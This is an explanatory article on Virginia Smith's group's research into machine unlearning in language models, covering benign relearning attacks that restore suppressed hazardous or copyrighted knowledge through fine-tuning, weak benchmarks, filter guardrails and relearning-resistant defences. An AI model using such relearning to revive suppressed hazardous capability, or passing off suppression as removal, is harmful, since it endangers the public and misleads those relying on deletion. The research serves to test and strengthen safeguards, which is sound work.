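# Virginia Smith on what machine unlearning can and cannot deliver for safety

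## Virginia Smith's position and what machine unlearning means

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, chosen data or knowledge. Developers use it when a language model has learned something it should not have, such as a private record, a copyrighted novel or a way to make a virus more dangerous. Virginia Smith, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that current unlearning methods mostly suppress particular outputs, while the underlying information often stays in the model and fairly mild interventions can bring it out again. She argues more generally that post-hoc methods, meaning safety measures developers apply after training, look good when researchers test them in isolation but fail once the model is part of a larger system, where people phrase questions in unplanned ways and train the model further.

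Smith is the Leonardo Associate Professor of Machine Learning at Carnegie Mellon. She first became known for federated learning, which trains a model across many devices or institutions without pooling their data, and MIT Technology Review named her one of its Innovators Under 35 for that work (*Virginia Smith*, 2021). She also works on privacy. *On privacy and personalization in federated learning* (Liu and Smith, 2023) describes how the pair's research on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a model, led to a first-place entry in a US and UK prize challenge.

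That history helps explain her standards. Differential privacy comes with a proof that covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, while the evidence that unlearning has worked in a language model is nearly always a benchmark score.

Most of the evidence for her view comes from papers she co-wrote, usually as last author, so their conclusions belong to all the co-authors. She speaks for herself in her talks and on a podcast.

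### Why anyone wants a model to forget

The oldest reason for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation, lets people ask a company to delete their data. A company can delete a customer's row from a database, but a neural network doesn't store each person's data in a separate record that can be removed. Researchers took up unlearning largely because of this problem, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Machine Unlearning in 2024*. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Smith's group, points out that it is still unclear what this right to be forgotten requires for a model, which is only derived from personal data.

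Language models memorise passages from their training text and can reproduce them word for word, so a publisher may want a copyrighted book removed from the model as well as from the training files. A developer might also want to remove hazardous knowledge about biological weapons or cyberattacks before releasing a model publicly.

These requests differ. A deletion request concerns a known record, whereas hazardous knowledge can't be traced to a particular record because a model can piece it together from many documents. In *Position*, a paper on the weakness of unlearning benchmarks with Smith as last author, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed keeping the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data, and calling the suppression of a topic "censorship" or "alignment". The proposal is sensible, but it did not catch on, even within their own research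 group. In *BLUR*, a later benchmark paper, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) again list bioweapons among the topics that unlearning might keep a model from discussing.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, the group's paper on how forgotten material returns, set the problem up as follows. Let $w$ be a model trained on a dataset $D$. The forget data $D_u \subseteq D$ is the part whose knowledge should go. An unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{M}_u$ takes the model and the forget data and returns an unlearned model:

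$$w_u = \mathcal{M}_u(w, D_u).$$

What must $w_u$ be like for this to count as success? Exact unlearning has a strict answer. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the procedure that trained the model in the first place, so that $w = \mathcal{A}(D)$. Exact unlearning then requires

$$w_u = \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_u),$$

which is the model that the same procedure would have produced if $D_u$ had never been there. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data. Kuo and colleagues, who define exactness this way, therefore have to fix the random seeds and keep the hardware and software identical in order to reproduce the same weights.

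Retraining from scratch on the remaining data trivially satisfies the definition, which is why researchers call it the gold standard. A model that never saw a record cannot retain anything that could be learned only from that record. But the usefulness of this guarantee depends on the choice of $D_u$. Retraining without one person's emails fulfills that person's deletion request. If $D_u$ is instead a set of virology papers, retraining removes their influence, but the model may still learn much of the same virology from textbooks.

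Retraining is rarely an option for large language models. A full training run costs too much to repeat for every request. Many people who want a model to forget something do not have the original dataset, because another company trained the model. Hu and colleagues add in the *BLUR* paper that even a developer who has the dataset may be unable to trace a behaviour to the documents that caused it, and so may not know what to put in $D_u$.

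Exact unlearning can take less computation than full retraining. A developer can split the data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion means retraining only one shard's model. With ten shards, this takes about a tenth of the work of full retraining, but the developer has to store and run ten models. Kuo and colleagues built a lighter scheme for fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). They acknowledge that these methods require the developer to have used the special training procedure from the start, which rules out any model already pretrained in the ordinary way, and to still have the data to be removed.

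Approximate unlearning settles for a cheaper update that makes the model behave roughly like $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_u)$. "Roughly" can have a precise meaning. A common version borrows from differential privacy and demands that, for every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[w_u \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_u) \in E] + \delta,$$

and that the inequality also hold with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone inspecting the result can hardly tell whether the developer unlearned or retrained. But as Kuo and colleagues note, such guarantees cover only special settings such as convex models, where training cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. It is not clear how to carry them over to the full fine-tuning of a language model.

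That leaves heuristics, which account for most unlearning of language models. Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss $L$, a measure of how badly the model predicts its text. Gradient ascent pushes the other way on the forget data,

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, \nabla L(w; D_u),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. The forget text becomes less likely. Notice that the retrained model appears nowhere in this formula. An objective about the probability of certain sentences stands in for a claim about what the weights contain, and Smith's criticism starts from that substitution.

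Without a retrained model to compare against, researchers test heuristic methods by asking the model questions. A forget set covers what the model should no longer handle, and a retain set covers what it should still handle well. WMDP, for example, is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A method succeeds on it by lowering accuracy on those questions to the level of guessing while leaving accuracy on general exam questions unchanged. Writers also use "forget set" for the training data $D_u$, which can cause confusion because WMDP's training data consists of articles, not the test questions.

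### Two models with the same answers

Suppose a developer retrains one model without $D_u$ and applies gradient ascent to another, whose weights still encode the material. If both models fail every question in the forget set, nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Only the retrained model is a case of removal. The second is a case of obfuscation, because the information is still recoverable even though the model no longer outputs it.

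A researcher can test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only suppressed it by training the model further, but not by just asking it the same questions again. Hu and colleagues fine-tune the unlearned model $w_u$ on auxiliary text $D'$ that is harmless, loosely related to the topic, and free of answers to the test questions, which gives a new model $w'$. They then compare scores on each question $q$, where $\mathrm{gen}(w,q)$ is the answer that model $w$ generates and $\mathrm{eval}$ grades it. By construction, $\mathrm{eval}(\mathrm{gen}(w,q),q)$ is high and $\mathrm{eval}(\mathrm{gen}(w_u,q),q)$ is low. If $\mathrm{eval}(\mathrm{gen}(w',q),q)$ rises again, the answers were still in the weights, since $D'$ did not contain them. Hu and colleagues call this benign relearning, and it worked against several popular unlearning methods.

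The argument depends on $D'$ not teaching the model the answers itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), a separate team from Carnegie Mellon and the UK AI Security Institute, object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that evaluations often put new information into the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the evaluators recovered old knowledge or taught it again. The best control would be to fine-tune a model retrained without $D_u$ on the same $D'$ and see whether it also learns the answers. This is practical for knowledge that a model acquired only in fine-tuning, but for a large pretrained model it requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

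The test also can't show that the information is gone. Recovering it from a clean $D'$ shows that it was still there, but failing to recover it shows only that one attempt failed.

Researchers at Yonsei University, in slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describe a version that needs no attack. A developer trains a model on mathematics examples until it can solve new problems, then has it forget the examples. If the model only suppresses them, it can still solve new problems, whereas retraining it without them removes the skill, assuming nothing else in the training data taught it. A model can therefore repeat none of the forgotten examples and still have a skill that shows they shaped it.

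How much obfuscation matters depends on the threat model, a statement of who might try to recover the information, what access they have and what they may do. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, either because the weights are public or because a company sells fine-tuning as a service. The attack requires that access, and they concede that a simple prompt filter might still defend against it. A company that keeps its weights private could reasonably decide that suppressing a hazardous topic is good enough, but suppression would not justify telling a customer who asked for deletion that the data are gone.

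### From the 2024 papers to the 2026 position paper

Smith developed her public case over 2024. In March she released a paper with Pratiksha Thaker and Yash Maurya on guardrails as baselines for unlearning. A guardrail is a prompt instruction or filter that blocks outputs without changing the model's weights.

The relearning work followed in June. In the workshop version, *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu, Fu and colleagues reported that a small and loosely related set of data could reverse the effects of unlearning, but the abstract did not explain why. In October 2024, Thaker and colleagues argued that popular benchmarks overstate how well models forget. When the relearning paper appeared at a main conference in 2025, it had its new title and included the diagnosis that current approximate methods "simply suppress the model outputs".

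In *Getting Lost in Machine Learning Safety Vibes*, a talk at Berkeley on 18 November, Smith (2024) drew these results together and added watermarking. She argued that unlearning, guardrails and watermarks give off positive safety "vibes" when researchers evaluate each in isolation but prove brittle as parts of larger systems. On unlearning, she pointed to the relearning result. She said current benchmarks hide deficiencies in guardrails as well as in methods that fine-tune the weights. Watermarking plants a hidden signal in a model's output so that others can later identify the output as machine-made. Smith reported that simple, scalable attacks erode this signal and expose fundamental trade-offs in watermark design. She closed by recommending safety by design, which means building safety in during development instead of patching it on afterwards.

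The talk is harsher on guardrails than the work behind it. Thaker and colleagues wrote that filters can be effective in practice, perhaps more so than methods that optimise the weights. Their main complaint was that a filter can score very well on a benchmark by exploiting the format of its questions. The two positions are compatible, since a guardrail is only a form of suppression, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for forgetting.

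Smith gave the talk again at the University of Pennsylvania on 2 April 2025, and the abstract in Penn Engineering's *Getting Lost in ML Safety Vibes* (2025) was substantially the same. By then her group was working on both unlearning methods and ways to test them. The exact unlearning paper came out that month, and in June *BLUR* gave other researchers a standard way to run the tests on which existing methods had done poorly.

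She also discussed unlearning for a general audience on GeekWire's *Does Compute*, a podcast that Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science makes with GeekWire Studios. The page for her episode, *Teaching Models to Forget Information*, has a recording and a short description about balancing safety, ethics and efficiency, but no transcript. According to a machine-made summary, also titled *Teaching Models to Forget Information* (2025), she argued that the knowledge stays latent in the network and that harmless fine-tuning can bring it back. The summary also attributes to her a point about watermarks that would explain the episode's mention of trade-offs. If a watermark survives heavy editing, a forger can doctor an image, keep the mark, and let the model's developer take the blame. An automatic summary is poor evidence of her exact words, but this one's account of unlearning agrees with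 what she had already published.

Suppression is plainly not enough when child sexual abuse material turns up in the training data of a model already in use. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) consider this case in *Position*, a July 2026 paper that Smith's group wrote with the child-protection organisation Thorn. They call for exact unlearning, because approximate methods fail under adversarial prompts and offer only probabilistic guarantees. They also admit that retraining can be prohibitively expensive, and that whoever finds the problem may struggle to get the original developer to do it. They have no method that meets these requirements, but they list robust unlearning among the most urgent open problems in the area. Smith's group has therefore not given up on the goal after two years of showing that current methods fail.

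## The relearning experiments on hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text

Smith's view rests mainly on the benign relearning paper. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the complete forget set, and so cannot retrain it on all the deleted material.

In one earlier experiment, Lynch and colleagues retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books after it had supposedly forgotten the series. Hu and colleagues point out that those books contain the answers to some of the test questions, so a correct answer proves very little. They therefore kept the answers out of their own relearning text.

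### Names, titles and passages

TOFU is a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A model can learn about them only through fine-tuning on TOFU, so it is easy to track what it has been taught about them. Hu and colleagues took a copy of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, that had been fine-tuned on TOFU, and used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of the authors. They then trained it on questions that mentioned one book by each of the ten and asked it to name their other books.

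They ran a similar experiment on Who's Harry Potter, a benchmark that tests whether a model has forgotten the Harry Potter books. The unlearning method trained Meta's Llama-2-7B to give generic answers in place of ones specific to the series. For relearning, they used text from the series with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. They then tested the model on ten quiz questions whose answer was Hermione Granger.

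On both benchmarks, the missing names came back in over 70% of tests when unlearning had run for only a few steps, and less often when it had run for longer. More relearning didn't always help the attacker. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps, as the model began to imitate its new training data. One model gave the right title after 30 steps but, after 48, gave an invented title that resembled the one book in the relearning text.

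The 70% figure is rough, because one test covered ten authors and the other used ten questions with the same answer. But the TOFU test has a very clean control. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU on the same relearning text, and it produced none of the missing titles. A model that had learned TOFU and then unlearned it for 30 steps produced them in 40% of tests at one stage of relearning and 20% by the last. The Hermione test has no such control, and one would not be very informative, since Llama-2 had almost certainly encountered her name in pretraining.

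The copyright experiment tested whether relearning could recover whole passages. Hu and colleagues made the chat version of Llama-2-7B memorise an eight-paragraph excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then unlearn it. They then trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4, with nothing from the excerpt. To test recovery, they gave the model the first half of 15 passages, each 80 words long, and measured how much its continuations overlapped with the novel using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1. Overlap rose well above the unlearned model's, especially when gradient ascent had been used for unlearning, but the recovery was partial. The model completed one sentence word for word, while in another case it produced memorised text from the wrong part of the excerpt. Training the original Llama-2 on the character facts alone left its score almost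 unchanged (0.1446 before, 0.1407 after), so it had not learned the passages from those facts.

### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP is closer to the case that matters for safety, because the model acquired the knowledge in pretraining and no one recorded how. Hu and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on general background from public sources, after screening out answers to the test questions. For the test, they asked 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 grade the written answers from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, the model averaged 5.92.

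The table shows the results of unlearning with LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget text as an answer the model should avoid.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning |
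|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 1 | 5.08 |

When Hu and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.27 and relearning raised it to 6.2. They warn that LoRA makes unlearning especially easy to reverse, although these numbers don't show it.

A score of 6.2 is 0.3 higher than the original model's, which is odd if relearning only restores what was there before. I would not read much into such a small gap, but the grading seems to reward fluency as well as knowledge.

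The unlearned models often wrote nonsense, repeating the same fragment, and GPT-4 gives that a 1 whatever knowledge the model retains. One relearned model answered a cybersecurity question with a fluent but general essay, which got a 6, compared with a 7 for the original model's answer.

A multiple-choice test in the appendix helps to separate recovered knowledge from recovered fluency, because it does not depend on how well a model writes. After gradient ascent, the model got 24.67% of answers right, about what guessing would give with four options. Training on relevant English text raised its score to 47.79%, similar text in German raised it to 43.76%, and gibberish left it at 25.05%. So fluency accounts for some of the rise in the written scores, but the model also recovered knowledge.

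RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text at a chosen layer. Relearning raised an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but its written answers barely improved, from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of them still repeated a single token. When Hu and colleagues reset the scrambled layer before relearning, the written score reached 4.84. The knowledge had apparently survived elsewhere in the network, and the damaged layer kept the model from expressing it in writing. An attacker who doesn't know which layer to reset would recover much less from an RMU model.

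Two other gaps limit what the experiment shows about deployed systems. Hu and colleagues did not test the attack on a model behind a prompt filter, where the attacker might also need a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards. They say it is unclear how the attack and a jailbreak would work together. The models they tested, released in 2023 and 2024, have at most 8 billion parameters. Common unlearning methods failed to suppress the WMDP knowledge in one of them, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, even before the attack.

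The WMDP experiment also lacks the control that makes the TOFU result convincing. The researchers did not test how much a model without the hazardous knowledge would learn from training on the same background text. Background text can help a model rule out wrong options without containing the right one. Feng and colleagues' objection that evaluators may be teaching the model instead of testing it therefore has some merit here.

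### Tests with independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that deals with most of this objection. They start from a definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if and only if

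$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning should give no clue to which year is correct.

Nobody can compute this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. They choose facts so that knowing some doesn't help with the others. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers on Llama 3 8B. The datasets covered historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

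Stronger unlearning didn't prevent relearning. In one run, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, but the model still recovered the unlearned dates.

Facts that a model had learned only in fine-tuning were harder to recover after unlearning with two of the three methods. For randomly generated birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% with those two, though it stayed high with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to undo. They used only one such dataset, but the result fits the TOFU experiment, where deeper unlearning made recovery harder. The evidence that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it therefore looks strongest for knowledge from pretraining, where hazardous knowledge usually comes from. Some methods may remove a good part of a record that a company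 added in fine-tuning.

The ideal control is a model retrained without the forget set, which is practical for small image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning unlearned classifiers on the retain set alone raised their accuracy on forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%. The model retrained from scratch stayed at 50%. This difference is very hard to explain unless the unlearned classifiers still held the information, although image classifiers are very different from language models.

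### Why harmless text brings answers back

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the way most methods define forgetting. For a text made up of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the forget loss is an average over single tokens:

$$F(w)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\ell_w(t_2\mid t_1)+\ell_w(t_3\mid t_1,t_2)+\dots+\ell_w(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})\Big).$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the penalty that a particular method uses, and each term covers one token and the text before it. Unlearning makes each token less likely given what precedes it. The sum does not directly target the associations between different parts of the text, so a model that regains one part may also regain another.

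They tested this with a toy example. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names until it had memorised them, with the pair "Anthony Mark" appearing a set number of times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and did not contain "Mark", and tested it on 100 new lists ending in "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced the pair again.

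| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made "Mark" unlikely after "Anthony", and training on text that never included "Mark" made it likely again. Every test list already ended in "Anthony", so the model wasn't just regaining the first name and continuing from there. The more often the two names had appeared together, the more easily "Mark" returned. A name that had followed "Anthony" only once did not return, which suggests that isolated facts may be safer from this kind of attack than well-connected ones.

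Another result from the toy example is harder to explain by associations alone. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in 9% of tests, no better than gibberish, while English women's names restored it in 20%. Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better, but the similarity that helped here may have been in the text's form.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested form against topic directly. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors and tried to recover the authors' full names. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same wording as the test, but of different authors. They measured similarity of form by counting the character edits $d$ needed to turn one sentence $s_1$ into another, $s_2$:

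$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

The set with matching wording scored 0.45 against the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the set about the same authors. The set with matching wording recovered more with all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors recovered nothing, even though the printed example contains the author's full name. Questions about different authors restored the names within a few updates.

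Their explanation is that unlearning weakens a model's ability to produce the stock phrasing of an answer ("The full name of the author is...") more than its ability to produce the name that follows. Training on the same phrasing restores it, and the model can then produce the name again. This revises Hu and colleagues' account of the mechanism but supports their conclusion about obfuscation, since questions about other people cannot teach a model the missing names.

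It is less clear how far the explanation extends beyond TOFU, because TOFU's questions follow unusually rigid templates. On Who's Harry Potter, Yoon and colleagues found that meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter when both got the same amount of training. They attribute much of the topic ranking in *BLUR* to unequal training. On WMDP, gibberish had no effect in Hu and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Counting character edits is also a crude way to measure sentence structure. The form of the text clearly matters, but its topic probably still matters for some kinds of knowledge.

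### Defences built to resist relearning

If rigid phrasing is the weak point, a developer can vary the wording of the forget questions. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase them before unlearning, and after 50 unlearning steps, relearning no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of its other abilities, with average utility on the retain set rising from 0.16 to 0.31. But the relearning set still used the original wording, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against more varied text.

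Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, make the model practise against small changes to its weights. Their approach, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), replaces the usual objective with

$$\min_w \left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L_f(w+\delta) + \lambda L_r(w)\right],$$

where $L_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The inner maximum finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\rho$, that does most to undo the forgetting. As the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains, ordinary NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where a small push is enough to reverse it. Fan and colleagues report consistently better resistance on WMDP and on MUSE, another unlearning benchmark.

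Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at which parts of the model's internal representations change. A few directions account for most of the variation in these representations. Unlearning mostly moves the model along those directions, and relearning moves it back, often by more than 90%. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that the share of the change recovered along direction $k$ after $T$ relearning steps is about

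$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Changes along low-variance directions should therefore last much longer. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), concentrates the unlearning there.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with the protocol of Deeb and Roger. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scores 57.6% and guessing gives 25%. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR filters the dominant directions out of each weight update.

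| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% |

MCU alone barely improves RMU. Most of the gain comes from combining techniques. On these questions, the combination with SAM does better than the one with MCU, even though Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent. Their best combination with MCU ended at 26.4% on the biology questions, compared with 64% for the original model, and lost almost nothing on general exam questions.

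These are large improvements on the methods that Smith's group broke, and they show that relearning does not defeat every unlearning method. They don't establish that the knowledge was removed, because the formula predicts that recovery along low-variance directions will be slow, not impossible. Xiao and colleagues tried a stronger attack aimed at the internal representations, and MCU held up best, but they did not test jailbreaks. Earlier defences have also failed under more thorough testing. Deeb and Roger got past one, RepNoise, by searching more widely over training settings. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a staged method that resists relearning better than standard unlearning, but raw text undid it more effectively than multiple-choice questions did.

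A more drastic approach is to discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) train a randomly initialised network to imitate the unlearned model, and the new network resists relearning. This is also good evidence for obfuscation, because the two networks behave alike, but the new one learned only from the original's outputs and did not inherit whatever was hidden in the original's weights. The drawback is the computing power needed to train a second network.

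Developers can also intervene during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) reports an experiment that combined filtering medical documents out of the training data with suppressing what the model learned about medicine. The researchers then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model. Models trained with both suppression and filtering needed more than those trained with filtering alone or those that underwent unlearning after training.

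Resistance to fine-tuning and absence of information are separate properties, so a model can be harder to teach than one that never saw the filtered documents. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model can contain no information about the target data and still recover the capability in a single training step. Fast relearning on data that teaches the answers is therefore weak evidence that a model had kept them. The relearning experiments from Smith's group avoid this problem where their controls are sound, because their argument depends on the model giving answers that the new training data did not contain, regardless of how quickly it gave them.

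## Why benchmark scores overstated forgetting

The relearning experiments alter an unlearned model before testing it. In the October 2024 position paper *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues changed only the questions. That was often enough to reveal information the model had supposedly forgotten, or to worsen its answers on subjects it was meant to retain.

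They first surveyed how researchers test unlearning. Of 72 papers from 2024 in a public list, 82% used separate forget and retain sets. Almost half used one of five benchmarks, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. The people who built these benchmarks had advised caution. WMDP's creators wrote that testing on it alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", and the position paper cites four papers that still tested on it alone.

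In their experiments, Thaker, Hu and colleagues assumed a user who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic, can't see the weights and doesn't try to trick the model. This is the weakest threat model they considered reasonable, so a method that fails under it can fail with ordinary users.

### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Every TOFU question is about a single author, whom the model should either have forgotten or still know. Thaker, Hu and colleagues put two questions in one prompt. In their example, they asked for the names of two authors, one born in Astana (in the forget set) and one born in Accra (in the retain set). A model retrained without the forget set made up an answer to the first question and named the second author correctly, which is the behaviour unlearning is supposed to imitate.

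The unlearned models treated the two authors alike. A model trained with preference optimization, which here teaches it to decline questions about the forget set, refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to pick out forbidden questions and corrupts them before the model processes them, let the prompt through, and the model named both authors.

With many such pairs, both methods scored much worse on the retained questions than when the same questions came alone, mostly because they refused everything. Gradient ascent's score started lower but stayed about the same. The paper's claim that unlearned models "uniformly fail" on combined questions is therefore too strong. The problem is worst for methods that sort prompts into two groups.

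The WMDP experiment used multiple-choice questions from the retain set, which covers general exam subjects. Thaker, Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text the model had unlearned. The right answer was still there and the new option was usually absurd, so the questions should have been no harder. Instead, overall accuracy fell by 27% for a model unlearned with RMU, to near the level of guessing, and by 12% for the original model.

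These losses are almost certainly in percentage points, though this isn't stated in the paper. RMU normally scores 57.1% on these exams, so losing 27 points leaves about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Losing 27% of the score would leave about 42%. A variant of RMU with extra adversarial training, meant to make it more robust, did worse than guessing in every subject.

RMU's design probably explains the result, since one hazardous word among the options may be enough to set off its scrambling.

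Reordering the options or rephrasing the question changes language models' scores on ordinary exams too, so unlearning explains only part of RMU's loss. The model before unlearning lost 12 points on the same altered questions. General brittleness therefore accounts for roughly that much of RMU's loss, and the other 15 points came from unlearning. This comparison is Thaker, Hu and colleagues' better answer to the objection that the experiment may reveal nothing about unlearning. They also argue that erratic results matter more in a privacy safeguard, where they can expose someone's data, than in an exam. The paired TOFU questions have a weaker control, because the paper prints one answer from the retrained model and doesn't give its score.

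Even on unaltered questions, an average score can hide a large loss in one subject. RMU scored 57.1% on general exams, only a point below the original model's 58.1%, but its accuracy on virology, which is part of the retain set, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for knowledge gaps in unlearned models by generating test cases around the unlearned material and beyond it. In the worst result, an unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the cases, although the original model could answer them. Because the search was designed to find failures, this figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

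### High scores with nothing removed

Almost every question-and-answer pair in TOFU contains the full name of the author it concerns. Thaker, Hu and colleagues used this to build a filter that replaces the model's reply with a short apology if the question or the reply contains a name from the forget set. The filter blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7% of those in the largest, where it missed one pair that gave only a surname. It blocked none of the retained questions.

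The model behind this filter is unchanged and still contains information about every author. Near-perfect accuracy on these questions therefore cannot be evidence that any information was removed. In real use, people would also easily bypass the filter by accident, since they refer to each other by nicknames, job titles and misspelled names.

TOFU has other measures that the filter does not pass so easily. One is the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to a question $q$:

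$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of wrong answers, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right one, and the exponents correct for length. A model that retains the answer gives $\tilde a$ a high probability, which makes the denominator large and $R$ small. The filter gives any answer containing the author's name a probability of zero. Most of the paraphrased right answers contain it, so for those the denominator is zero and $R$ is undefined. TOFU also compares a model's scores statistically with those of a retrained model, and a system that always gives the same apology would fail that comparison.

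The idea came from the group's earlier paper, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, in which Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried simple prompts and filters on three popular benchmarks. Their first filter for names searched only the model's answers but still blocked 100%, 94% and 92% of the questions in the three TOFU forget sets.

WMDP needed a different filter because a one-letter reply contains nothing to search for. The researchers had Llama-2-7B judge whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, they told the model under test to give a random wrong answer. An extra step let questions on unrelated subjects through. The table compares this filter with RMU and SSD, two methods that change the weights. Lower scores are better in the WMDP columns, and higher scores are better on the exams.

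| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Exam filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 56.6% |

The filter does much worse than RMU on hazardous questions, so the paper's description of guardrails as comparable to fine-tuning is too favorable here. But the filter does about as well as SSD with far less damage to general knowledge, and its instructions never mention weapons or hacking. It picks out expert-level questions, which happens to be a good way to tell WMDP's forget set from its retain set.

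Guardrails can also harm a model's other abilities. On Who's Harry Potter, instructing Llama-2-7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved its familiarity with them. The instruction also cut its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%.

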